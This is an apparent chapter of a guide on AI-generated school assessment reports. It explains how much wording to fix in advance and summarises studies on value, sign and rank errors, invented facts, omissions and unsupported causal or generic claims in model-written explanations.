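A model may also ignore some of the data it receives. Hooshyar and colleagues describe an experiment by Borchers and Shou, who took 75 real tutoring situations and removed one piece of information at a time, such as a hint or the student's wrong steps. They gave the full and reduced versions to three models, including GPT-4o, and compared the 1,350 responses. The responses changed reliably only when the student's wrong steps were missing. Current models may do better, but a developer can check by running the same kind of test on a reporting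 system. If deleting "Could be chance: yes" from the sheet doesn't change the report, the model was probably not using it.

### Four degrees of freedom

The designer also decides how much of the wording to fix in advance. The options below run from least to most freedom for the model, illustrated with invented sentences about Pupil K.

| Option | What the teacher might read | Detail lost | What someone must check |
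|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentences | "This pupil has answered too few fractions questions to judge." | The score, and anything particular to K | Every sentence once, and the rule that selects it |
| Templates with slots | "K got 1 of 4 fractions items right. A few more questions would help to show whether K needs support." | Patterns that nobody planned for | Every template, with ordinary and extreme values |
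| Approved phrases | "Look at fractions first. K got 1 of 4 items right. This is too few to judge." | Anything outside the list of phrases | Every phrase once, and the choice of phrases in each report |
| Free generation | "K is finding fractions difficult, with only 1 of 4 correct, and may be losing confidence." | Nothing in principle | Every claim in every report |

Fixed sentences are the easiest to check, but they tell K's teacher the least. Templates add the figures, but they can go wrong with values nobody tested. If scores fall, "The average was [change] marks higher in spring" becomes "The average was −0.8 marks higher in spring". There are usually few enough cases to check them all. A topic with four items has six possible results, from none right to all four right, plus "not taken". Five such topics need only 30 versions of the sentence. One person can read these in a few minutes,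 although they combine into 7,776 different reports.

Neither option needs a language model when the software produces a report. A model can still draft the sentences beforehand for staff to edit, which makes it practical to write far more of them.

A model limited to approved phrases chooses some from a list and puts them in order. The report can still be wrong, even though staff have approved every word, if the model picks a phrase that does not fit K or leaves out the caution. Choosing four phrases from twelve and ordering them gives 11,880 possible sequences, too many for anyone to read. Attaching a condition to each phrase helps. For example, "Ready to move on" might require 20 items on the topic, and a program could reject any report that breaks this rule. The designer also has to decide whether the model may join phrases with its own words, because putting "because" between two approved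 phrases makes a causal claim that nobody approved.

Free generation can use anything in the input and adapt to the reader, but every new report has to be checked. If reports on all 25 pupils made seven claims each, like the invented class report, someone would have to check 175 new claims every term. Instructions in the prompt make unwanted text less likely but don't rule it out. Villamañe and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep improvement strategies out of one section, and it did so in the example they published.

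A system can mix these options within one report. It makes sense to set the wording in advance for judgements about individual pupils, statements about chance and anything about causes, because mistakes there can do harm and are hard for a teacher to spot. The model could have more freedom with ideas for a fractions lesson, because a teacher can assess those by reading them.

### Standard 6.11 and state tests

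Lorié and Dadey cite Standard 6.11 of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which covers automatically generated interpretations. Three American organizations publish these standards: the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME).

The developer can provide everything the rule requires for the template sentence about K. The source is four items on the spring quiz, the rationale is that four items are too few to judge a pupil, and the empirical basis is the research on short subscores. The limitation is that the quiz does not cover K's other work. The developer would have no source for the phrase "may be losing confidence".

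Lorié and Dadey classify reporting systems by the data they use and by how much of their wording is written before testing rather than generated for each report. The data can be scores and subscores alone, answers to individual items, or outside information such as the pupil's curriculum or past results. A conventional state report uses scores and fixed wording. Lorié and Dadey also discuss work by Guo and colleagues, who used richer data from NAEP, the American national survey of pupils' achievement, including time spent on questions and use of on-screen tools. Guo and colleagues describe pupils with a set of profiles that they validated in advance, so the wording stays fixed. The Basque system combines individual exam results and course information with free wording, so it is far along both dimensions.

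Lorié and Dadey argue that a system becomes harder to justify as it uses more information beyond scores. An AI model that works from pupils' raw answers may not measure the same thing as the statistical model behind the scores. They imagine a test on which many pupils score as proficient, but the AI analysis of their answers indicates that they need significant support on key learning standards. A teacher who received both results could not tell which to act on.

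The Basque work suggests an exception, because the labels "individual" and "group" were extra data but made the text easier to justify by explaining what the existing marks meant. Adding information about a pupil's home life would make the text harder to justify, since it would invite new, untested conclusions about the pupil.

Lorié and Dadey doubt that today's state tests can use text written on the fly, but they see a role for language models before testing, such as drafting more detailed descriptions of what pupils in each score range can do. They also suggest templates that experts vet during test development, and a way to trace each generated statement to its evidence. The main barrier they see is that state tests generally support conclusions no more specific than broad reporting categories. Better wording cannot remove that limit, just as it cannot make K's four answers enough for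 a diagnosis.

That verdict applies to official tests whose results a state has to defend. A classroom quiz usually has lower stakes, and the report's reader knows the pupils. A school might therefore reasonably allow the model more freedom in what it writes, although a claim with no source is a poor basis for action in either setting.

The three bodies are revising the standards, and the new edition may deal with AI more directly. Zahner describes a survey in which NCME members asked for the new edition to cover AI and automation. AERA and NCME held a joint session on major changes proposed to the chapters on test operations, but the session's published description does not give the new wording. In June, NCME's *President's Message* (2026) reported that the revision was on track for public comment in early autumn. That autumn, the comments page of APA (2026) listed a resolution on child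 maltreatment but no draft of the standards. This is only weak evidence of a delay, because APA keeps its consultation documents behind a login. The 2014 wording applies until the three bodies adopt a new edition.

### Questions that no template covers

A serious weakness of fixed text is that it answers only the questions its designers foresaw. Suppose 12 pupils in the invented class were on a school trip during the week of fractions lessons, and the teacher wants to know whether they did worse on the fractions items. Nobody would have written a template for that question, but the answer may matter more for next week's teaching than anything in the standard report. Villamañe and colleagues plan to let teachers type their own questions about a chart. Lorié and Dadey also see a use for chat interfaces, but warn that chatbots are notorious for making things up and need careful design.

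Teachers can ask questions in their own words even when the answers come from fixed templates. The language model turns the question into a calculation, and a program runs it and puts the result into a template: "The 12 pupils on the trip averaged 2.1 of 4 fractions items right, and the other 13 averaged 2.9. With groups this small, the gap could be chance." The same template works for any comparison of two groups. The model could still turn the question into the wrong calculation, but the answer shows which pupils the program compared, so the teacher has a good chance of noticing.

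This does not work for a question such as "Why did K do badly?", because no calculation on these data can answer it. A fixed reply that the data do not show the reason would be accurate but not much help. Free text can be useful if the model suggests things for the teacher to check, such as whether K missed the lessons or misread the questions, without presenting any of them as the explanation.

Letting teachers ask any question also brings back the risk that, among many comparisons, some will show a difference only by chance. The program should therefore count the comparisons a teacher has asked for and show that number beside each answer.

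## Statements that contradict the figures or are missing from them

Anyone who has the source data can identify some errors in a report without knowing statistics or the pupils. For example, the first sentence of the invented report, "Scores rose 8%", is wrong. The mean rose from 12.0 marks out of 20 in autumn to 12.8, or from 60% to 64%, which is an increase of 4 percentage points, or 6.7% of the autumn mean. A misplaced decimal point in the 0.8-mark increase could have produced the 8.

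### Values and units

"Scores rose 8%" also leaves out what the 8% is a percentage of. Even when the arithmetic is right, two reports could give the same gain as "4%" and "6.7%" because they used different bases. A head teacher comparing two classes would then think that one had done better. A percentage is therefore worth checking if the report doesn't say what it is a percentage of.

Unit errors are easy to miss because they often keep the right digits. "The class averaged 12.8%" is wrong when the average is 12.8 marks out of 20, which is 64%. "Platform time accounts for 35% of the differences in scores" treats a correlation of 0.35 as a share, but the share is the correlation squared, about 12%. The clue to both errors is a percentage with the same digits as a mark or a correlation in the data.

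A wrong value is easier to find, as long as the reader checks which group it belongs to. For example, "Boys averaged 13.4" is wrong because 13.4 is the girls' average in the spring results.

### Most, all and none

A statement that uses "most", "all" or "none" is also a claim about numbers, though a reader looking for digits will miss it. "Most pupils improved" is true of the invented class if at least 13 of the 25 scored higher in spring. The mean can rise even if fewer than 13 did, so checking the statement requires counting the pupils whose scores rose.

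In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested how well four models make true statements about the data in a table. They had GPT-5.5 make up 100 tables on subjects such as health, sport and household finance, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns. Each model wrote 20 statements per table, for example that everyone with a body mass index above 30 was over 40 years old, and then wrote a program to check its statements against the table. By this check, 48.7% of the statements from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, were true, compared with 93.8% from GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the four.

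At least 96% of each model's statements used only columns and values that were in the table. For Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 100%, yet about half of its statements were false. So a teacher can't tell that a statement is true just by finding its names and numbers in the table.

The checking programs also made mistakes, mostly by rejecting true statements. People checked each model's statements about 30 tables and judged 56% of those from Llama 3.1 8B and 96.5% of those from GPT-OSS-120B to be true. Even at the higher rate, a set of 20 statements would contain 0.7 false ones on average.

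### Rank and sign

Reports that explain a prediction can go wrong in two more ways. A feature attribution is a number saying how far one input, or feature, pushed a prediction up or down. SHAP, a common method of computing it, averages the effect of a feature over all possible combinations of the others. Suppose a statistical model predicts Pupil K's risk of failing the summer exam and SHAP gives these attributions, where a plus means higher risk:

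> Absences: +0.12
> Homework handed in: −0.08
> Quiz average: +0.03

"The quiz average matters most" is a rank error, because the quiz average has the smallest effect of the three factors. "K's homework record adds to the risk" is a sign error, which is a claim that a factor raised a prediction when it actually lowered it, or the reverse. A reader can easily spot both errors by comparing the text with the list. Without the list, a reader can only suspect an error, for example when everything in the explanation counts against the pupil.

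Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured these errors in explanations of 400 unfavourable decisions, 100 from each of four public datasets. One dataset covers 649 secondary students at two Portuguese schools, and another covers about 20,000 law students. The other two contain loan applications from 1970s Germany and a survey of private-sector employees in Saudi Arabia. For each dataset, the team trained a statistical model to predict a bad outcome and based a hypothetical decision on the prediction. For example, a secondary student with a predicted risk of failing of 10% or more would have to take remedial classes.

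Five language models then received each person's data and the three features with the largest SHAP values, including the signs of those values. Each model wrote that person an explanation of up to 250 words. A sixth model listed the value, direction and order that each text gave for the features, and a program compared the list with the source data. In a hand check of 100 texts, the list was fully correct for 94.

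The table gives the percentage of claims that were correct. The first three columns of figures cover all four datasets, and the last two cover only the secondary students.

| Model | Value | Sign | Rank | Sign, students | Rank, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 88.0 | 83.3 |
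| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 72.1 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 57.3 |

The two lowest-ranked models, both small, got only 71% and 76% of signs right, although more than 90% of their values were correct. GPT-4o mini, one of the two, gave three factors in each explanation and reversed the sign of nearly one per pupil. A teacher who spot-checked the numbers in its report would find nearly all of them accurate and might reasonably trust the rest.

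Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better, but at its error rate, reports on a class of 25 students with three factors each would still contain about one reversed factor. Most rank errors were milder, and in 82% of them the text named the right three features in the wrong order.

At the prices listed in the study, even the most expensive of the five models would probably write one of these explanations for less than a US cent, so cost is a weak reason for a school to choose a small model. Data protection is a better reason, because a school can run a small model on its own computers without sending pupils' records to another company.

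### How signs get reversed

In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. The two small models did this with 51–59% of favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods, because they sound reasonable but contradict the attributions. In the German data, for example, a credit history labelled "critical" and the lack of a checking account both counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described either feature correctly.

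The team found two mechanisms by reading the texts. In the first, the language model's prior expectation overrides the data. Having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted risk that a Saudi employee would leave. GPT-4o mini said it raised the risk in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That is a sensible belief about employees in general, but the statistical model didn't make its prediction that way. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, had already seen language models "correct" signs that looked counterintuitive.

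In the second mechanism, the model misstates the facts to justify the decision. For a third of the secondary students, all three top features pointed towards passing. The low threshold probably explains many of these cases, since a student with a 12% risk of failing would very likely pass but still had to take remedial classes. The prompt required an explanation of the decision, but none of the top three features provided one. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large justified it by describing good features as bad ones, and wrote of "challenges in the past" to students who had never failed a class.

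GPT-4o mini went further with the Saudi employees and misstated the data. It wrote to people who had received outside job offers that they had few, and that this might suggest "a lack of confidence in your current role". An accurate explanation would have been that the main factors were favourable and the decision followed from a low threshold. A reader can sometimes catch this kind of error by checking the pupil's record, where the supposed problem looks good.

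#### A loan explained backwards

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit-scoring system and audited one of its explanations in detail. The system used Microsoft's phi-2, a language model that is very small by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The prompt contained the applicant's details, the four strongest drivers of the prediction, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. It also included an instruction to explain, without jargon or numerals, how named features changed the risk.

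The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The system put the risk of default at 94%. Phi-2 wrote that the risk was high because of age, income and home ownership status, and that the venture purpose raised it further. The audit compared these four propositions with the attributions:

| Feature | Attribution | Direction in the text | Correct? |
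|---|---|---|---|
| Size of loan | +0.330 | Not mentioned | Omitted |
| Renting | +0.118 | Raises risk | Yes |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 | Raises risk | No |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk | No |
| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk | No |

Three of the four checkable claims in the text stated the opposite of the evidence. The text also left out the size of the loan, which had nearly three times the effect of any other feature and was the obvious thing to mention to someone asking to borrow a year's income. But it reads well and gets the overall level of risk right, so a loan officer might easily accept it.

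Pratama and Tseng wrote in an earlier draft that the system's explanations accurately reflected the attributions. This single case refutes that claim. It also shows that the text can have wrong signs even when the prompt contains the right ones and gives strict instructions. As they acknowledge, the case gives no estimate of how often the error happens. It also cannot show what a larger model would have done.

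The attributions were themselves uncertain. They combined SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, and the two methods largely agreed on which features mattered but not on their order. The audit shows that the text was unfaithful to its input, but not how well that input described the credit model.

#### Does disbelief cause errors?

Pratama and Tseng suggest that phi-2 relied on what it had already learned about credit rather than on the evidence, much like the first mechanism above. If this happens generally, models should make more errors when the data contradict what they have learned. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues tested this on nine models with public weights in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026).

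One set of facts covered real Czech and Slovak places, people and events. A second set made these facts false by swapping in other names or dates of the same type, and a third used fictional names. The models had to put one to nine facts into a few sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a minority language spoken in Germany. A model judge, Kimi K3, rated how faithful each text was to its input on a scale from 1 to 5.

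Items with false facts scored on average only 0.049 points lower than the same items with true facts. For the two largest models, the averages were 4.94 for true facts and 4.92 for false ones. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative did not help.

The choice of judge mattered more. The estimated penalty was 0.177 with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, over three times as large as with Kimi K3, but DeepSeek's ratings matched human ratings much less closely than Kimi K3's did. If the team had used only DeepSeek, it could have reported a clear effect that came mostly from the judge.

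Some texts showed a conflict between the data and what a model had learned. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. A history teacher would welcome the correction, but a model that did the same in a school report could replace a pupil's surprising mark with a more likely one.

This result is compatible with the fairness study because the tasks were different. Kochelka and colleagues asked models to restate facts, many of them obscure. When asked to sort the inputs into true, false and fictional, the smallest models did little better than guessing, and the largest were right just over half the time. Van den Bulck and colleagues asked models to explain a decision using features such as experience and savings, about which any model has expectations. Together, the two studies suggest that models are fairly reliable when they only have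 to repeat surprising data, and less reliable when they have to explain why something happened. No study here varied only the task, so this remains a guess.

A school can test its own system by making up a pupil with unexpected data, such as many absences and excellent marks, and checking whether the report states both facts correctly.

### Who receives the wrong explanation

A model can make the same error for everyone and still harm some groups more than others. In the Saudi data, 53% of the women and 26% of the men had one to five years of experience, and GPT-4o mini kept reversing the sign for that value. As a result, the model gave the correct sign for the most important feature to 37% of women and 70% of men. It did so for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of older employees.

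Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether the model was reacting to age itself by changing only the age label. When the younger employees were labeled as older, the share with a correct sign changed little, from 34% to 32%. So the errors came from the other data, and hiding a person's age or sex would not remove them. When such details were hidden, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on values for women fell from 95.6% to 84.2%.

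Among the secondary students, those in poorer health were more likely to have three favourable features and still face remedial classes. When the language models were not given information about health, Ministral 14B got 56% of signs right for students in poorer health and 75% for those in good health. Mistral Large got 83% and 92% right, respectively.

The study found 19 significant differences in accuracy between groups, none of them for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, which made too few errors for a gap to show. Small gaps could still exist, since the study used only 100 cases per dataset, with one prompt and one text per case.

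Accurate models can still treat groups differently in ways that checking the figures won't reveal. In the student data, GPT-4.1 wrote less positively to boys than to girls. On a scale from −1 (only negative words) to 1 (only positive words), its average was 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls. When the team relabelled the girls as boys, their average fell to 0.36, and when it withheld sex from the prompt, the averages no longer differed significantly. Withholding sex therefore helps with tone, and a school that uses a model to write to pupils has little reason to include it in the prompt.

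### Invented facts

"K missed three lessons in February" would be an invented fact in a report on the example class, because the source data don't cover attendance. The sign of an invented fact is a detail that could not have come from any column in the data. A teacher who knows K may recognise the statement as wrong, but a governor or a new member of staff would have to ask where it came from.

Such additions are rare when a strong model only has to restate a few facts. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, the judge found unsupported information in fewer than 1% of texts from the two largest models. For the three smallest, the share was 4% to 13%, depending on whether the model took the input to be true, false or fictional.

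Models can also take a fact from the data and invent a role for it. GPT-4o mini mentioned health to 28% of the Portuguese students in poorer health and to 2% of the others. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome. This claim contradicts the source data, because the prompt had stated that the prediction did not use health. More often, the data contain no information about causes, which makes an invented cause harder to check, as the next section explains.

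### Omissions

An omission is hard to find by reading the report, because every sentence in it may be correct. It is better to start from the data, mark the largest effects, the lowest and highest results and any gaps in the records, and then look for each in the text. Counting the pupils also helps, and would have revealed that three were missing from the eye-movement report.

A short report has to leave most things out, and an omission matters only if the missing fact would change what the reader concludes. If a report says "K got 1 of 4 fractions items right", adding the date of the quiz would change the reader's conclusion little, but adding that K left after ten minutes to see the nurse would change it a good deal. If the source data never included the nurse visit, only someone who was there could supply it.

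The five models in the fairness study rarely left out a main factor. Even Ministral 14B mentioned 94% of the three top features. But under a word limit, any added text, even if it seems harmless, takes space from other content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no part in the decision. Texts with this disclaimer mentioned 11% of the features outside the top three, compared with 24% for texts without it.

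Non-white applicants therefore learned less about their own cases. Their explanations covered 15% of these further features when the prompt included race and gender, and 28% when it did not. The disclaimer was true, and a designer could print it as a fixed sentence outside the word limit so that it doesn't displace these features.

### Older error rates and newer models

Researchers measured such errors in other subjects before they looked at explanations of predictions. The general task of writing text from tables or other structured records is called data-to-text generation. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) gave three open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, newly collected records that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. More than 80% of the models' texts contained at least one error of meaning, according to both human annotators and a measure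 based on GPT-4.

That figure still circulates, but it describes models that are now very old. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, ran newer models on the same five kinds of data, with GPT-5.1 as the main judge. They report the average number of errors per text:

| Data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
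| Encyclopedia facts | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Ice hockey games | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.38 |
| Weather forecasts | 0.76 | 2.53 | 6.10 |
| Phone specifications | 1.05 | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| Charts | 0.53 | 0.99 | 2.11 |

The average number of errors per text sets an upper limit on the share of texts with an error, because each faulty text contains at least one. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.57 errors per text over the five kinds of data, so at most 57% of its texts had an error, compared with over 80% for the 2024 models. The true share is probably lower, because some texts will have had several errors. The two studies used different judges, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

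The type of data made a large difference. Most of the systems tested made the most errors on weather forecasts, which required them to summarise long series of readings. A term of daily attendance marks is closer to such a series than to a short list of facts, which is another reason to have a program summarise such records before a language model writes about them.

Mahapatra, Roy and Garain's *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size* (2025) found that larger models generally made fewer errors, though its title seems to say the opposite. Errors fell quickly at first as models grew, then levelled off at around 3 to 4 billion parameters. The study tested models from the early 2020s with at most 13 billion parameters, and scored them only with automatic measures.

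Newer results don't support a limit at that size. In tests by Eida and colleagues, 49% of statements were true for the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 71% for the version with 70 billion. Training can also reduce errors. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on texts written by a larger model, its errors on ice hockey games fell from 1.38 to 0.03 per text. A model can avoid errors by saying less, but they found that the trained model covered more of the data than before.

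In a 2024 data-to-text competition, systems that used more resources did better (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025). Language models used as judges mostly ranked the systems in the same order as people did but gave higher scores, so a high average from a model judge may partly reflect lenient scoring.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 as writers, and those models probably have lower error rates than any given here. Schools cannot assume they are getting one of those models, because a supplier may use a small model to save money or to keep data on its own servers. The figures come from different tasks and count different things, so they cannot be combined into an error rate for school reports. A later section describes a claim-by-claim count for reports on health diaries.

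Rank, sign and value are easy to check when the source data are available. A program can compare them with the data before anyone reads the report, as He and Martens (2026) describe in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. The errors in the next section are harder to detect because the source data do not contain the information needed to check them.

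## Unsupported causes, diagnoses and certainty

The sentence "Boys are falling behind because they are less engaged" would be unfounded even if a program could confirm every figure behind it. In the invented class, the boys averaged less than the girls in spring, but nothing in the data compares how engaged the two groups were, let alone shows that engagement caused the gap. Because the error is in the inference, a reader can find it only by asking what other explanations would fit the same figures.

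### One school's early-years results

Teachers in England assess children at about age five against early learning goals and record whether each child has reached the expected level. In *The data didn't say that!*, the education consultant Ruth Swailes (2026) describes a company's analysis of one school's results, which the headteacher had sent her. Attainment was below national figures in writing, in number, and in listening, attention and understanding, and boys' and girls' results differed. The text of the analysis, which Swailes realised an AI system had written, also explained these gaps and prescribed a remedy for each explanation.

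| Explanation | Remedy | What the results left open |
|---|---|---|
| Poor listening and attention hold back mathematics and literacy. | Daily sessions on sitting still, making eye contact and "good listening" | Whether the same children missed these goals |
| Weak fine motor control lowers boys' writing. | A "fine motor gym", daily worksheets and activities meant to appeal to boys | Whether the boys had trouble forming letters, knowing sounds or finding something to write |
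| The classroom does not suit "male learning styles". | More structured outdoor learning, with directed activities | Whether the boys were disengaged at all |

Swailes had seen these children engaged, cooperative and eager to learn. She also thought the first remedy could do harm. A child can sit still without listening, and eye contact distresses some autistic children.

This is one consultant's account. Swailes does not name the school or the company or publish the analysis, so nobody else can check its wording or tell which model wrote it. Her main objection does not depend on those details, because it concerns what group percentages can show.

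### What two percentages leave open

Suppose nine children in a class of 30 missed the listening goal and nine missed the number goal. They could be the same nine children or 18 different ones. In general, if *a* and *b* children out of *n* miss two goals, the number who missed both is at least *a* + *b* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. The percentages who missed each goal guarantee an overlap only if they add up to more than 100. If no child missed both goals, all the children who struggled with number had met the listening goal, and there would be little reason to give them listening lessons.

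Records for individual children would settle the overlap but not the cause. Suppose six children missed both goals. Then six of the nine who missed the listening goal also missed the number goal, compared with three of the other 21, which looks like strong support for listening lessons. But children in one class can be almost a year apart in age, which is a lot at five. Splitting this invented class by age gives a different picture:

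| Share who missed the number goal | Among those who missed the listening goal | Among those who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole class | 6 of 9 | 3 of 21 |
| Youngest 12 children | 6 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Other 18 children | 0 of 1 | 0 of 17 |

Among the youngest 12, three-quarters missed the number goal whether or not they had met the listening goal. Age accounts for the whole link between the two goals, so these figures are no reason to expect listening lessons to help with number. The groups are also too small to prove that age was the cause.

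One way to test a claimed cause is to name a rival explanation and the data that would distinguish the two. Here the rival is age, and the school already holds the dates of birth. For "More platform time raises scores", a rival is that pupils who were already strong chose to log more minutes. Autumn scores would help, because if the rival is right, the heavy users were ahead before they logged the minutes. A firmer answer would need a trial that gave extra time to randomly chosen pupils. For the gap between boys and girls, one rival is chance, which data on 12 boys and 13 girls cannot rule out. If nobody can say what data would distinguish a cause from its rival, the report should leave the cause out.

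### How readily models supply a cause

People also mistake associations for causes without AI. Full Fact's *Government research doesn’t prove screen time ‘damages’ toddlers’ speech* (2026) describes how the Guardian, BBC News and the Telegraph reported that large amounts of screen time damaged young children's vocabulary. The research had found an association and included a specific warning that this did not prove a cause. All three outlets amended their articles after Full Fact contacted them.

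*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models infer causes where there are none. The study used 1,000 invented medical scenarios in which patients recovered equally often with and without a treatment, for example 40% of the time in both groups. Three models from 2024 were given lists of 20 to 100 patients and rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 (no effect) to 100 (total effectiveness). GPT-4o mini's ratings averaged 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 33. GPT-4o mini never answered 0. Ratings were no lower for made-up diseases and drugs, so the models were not simply relying on training text about particular medicines.

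The models had to turn a long list into one number without being prompted to tally the cases first. The models may also avoid the ends of a rating scale. A current model that counted the recoveries with a few lines of code would probably do much better. The experiment mainly raises concerns about systems that give a model raw records and prompt it to judge what worked.

The user's question can also introduce an unsupported cause. An earlier study, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2024), gave the same three models 100 research abstracts about meaningless correlations, such as one between UFO sightings in Utah and American patents, and asked for a catchy headline. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini presented the link as causal about a third of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often. All three wrote more causal headlines when the user described the finding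 as causal. Asking for a catchy headline invites exaggeration, so these rates are weak evidence about school reports. But a teacher who types "Why does low engagement hurt boys' scores?" also assumes a cause, and the model may well repeat that assumption.

### From twelve boys to boys in general

The phrase "male learning styles" adds a stereotype to the causal claim. The stereotype fills a gap where there are no figures, whereas the expectations described in the previous section overrode figures that were there. One way to spot such a stereotype is to ask whether the model would have written "female learning styles" if girls had been behind. A designer can test this by swapping the labels "boys" and "girls" in the source data and comparing the explanations.

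Even without an explanation, "Boys are falling behind" covers more than 12 pupils. Linguists call this a generic, a sentence that describes a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, counted how often language models broaden claims when they summarise research, by introducing generics, changing the past tense to the present, or turning descriptions into recommendations. The invented report makes all three changes. It turns the boys' average into a statement about boys in general, K's four answers into a claim that K currently lacks understanding, and a correlation into advice.

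Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad claims in their conclusions. The table gives the number of summaries that did:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
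| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models more likely to write broad claims. In a separate comparison on full medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad claim were almost five times as high for models as for human experts. Both results come from models that are now old. Peters and Chin-Yee counted broader wording whether or not the evidence justified it, so some of the broad claims may have been true.

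Readers may also disagree about what a generic means. *Generics in science communication* (2026) finds that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generic sentences about research findings differently. Writing "the 12 boys in this class averaged 12.1" avoids the problem.

### What did someone observe?

"Pupil K has not grasped fractions" is a diagnosis in a loose sense, because it describes something inside the pupil that nobody can see directly. Words such as "anxious", "disengaged" and "lacks confidence" do the same. A reader can test such a claim by asking what someone observed. K got one question out of four right, which could be due to a gap in understanding, a misread question or a bad morning. Lower writing results are just as ambiguous. Swailes accepts that exercises for fine motor control might be exactly what one child needs, but they would not help a child who can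 form letters and has little to write about.

A measure can also work for a population but be unsuitable for judging one child. Nesta, a British innovation charity, gives the example of the Ages and Stages Questionnaire, which is useful for tracking young children's development nationally. Councils also use it to screen individual children, although that is not its purpose.

*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models go beyond what the data show about a person. The researchers used phone-sensor data and mood questionnaires from American college students, and selected days when a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. Three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5 nano, wrote 14,922 explanations of these days. A model judge answered 16 yes-or-no questions about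 each explanation, such as whether it inferred a psychological state that the evidence did not directly support.

When the prompt only asked what might have caused the unusual day, the judge found 2.2 to 2.7 of the 16 faults per explanation, depending on the dataset. The models usually described the day correctly and then attributed it to something like stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. Unsupported causes were the most common kind of fault, followed by overconfidence and diagnosis. But if a student's days roughly follow a bell curve, about one in six will be that far below average anyway, so many of these days may have had no special cause.

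Adding more data did not reliably reduce these faults. In one dataset, adding phone use, class schedules and deadlines left the fault rate almost unchanged. A deadline makes it easy to write about stress, but it doesn't show that the student felt stressed. Instructions to stay within the evidence and admit uncertainty cut the faults by about 60% for GPT-5 nano, but by only 6% to 18% for Qwen.

These rates depend on the judge. Two of the researchers scored 100 explanations themselves and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation had any fault. That check tested whether people could apply the questions consistently, not how accurate the judge was.

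### Why "may suggest" is not a repair

A designer might try to fix these problems by telling the model to write more cautiously. The middle column below shows the likely result for the invented report.

| Original sentence | With a hedge | What the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Boys are falling behind because they are less engaged. | Boys' lower scores may suggest that they are less engaged. | In spring the 12 boys averaged 12.1 and the 13 girls 13.4. A gap of this size could be chance, and the data do not show how engaged anyone was. |
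| Pupil K has not grasped fractions. | Pupil K may not have grasped fractions. | K got 1 of 4 fractions items right in spring. That is too few items to judge what K understands. |
| More platform time raises scores, so pupils should get more of it. | More platform time may raise scores, so pupils could benefit from more of it. | Pupils who logged more minutes tended to score somewhat higher in spring. The data do not show whether the extra minutes helped, so they are no reason to give pupils more. |

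Zhu and colleagues write that "hedging is not equivalent to grounding", and the hedged sentence about boys is still unsupported. The scores "may suggest" low engagement, but they fit tiredness, a hard quiz or seats at the back of the room equally well. Hedging improves the claim about K more, because four answers are at least some evidence about fractions.

Readers may not notice the hedge. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) puts claims such as "may cause" in the same category as "is associated with" because general readers often have difficulty telling them apart. A teacher could therefore take even "tended to score somewhat higher" as a hint about causes, so the third column states outright what the data do not show.

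### Wording that does not follow the evidence

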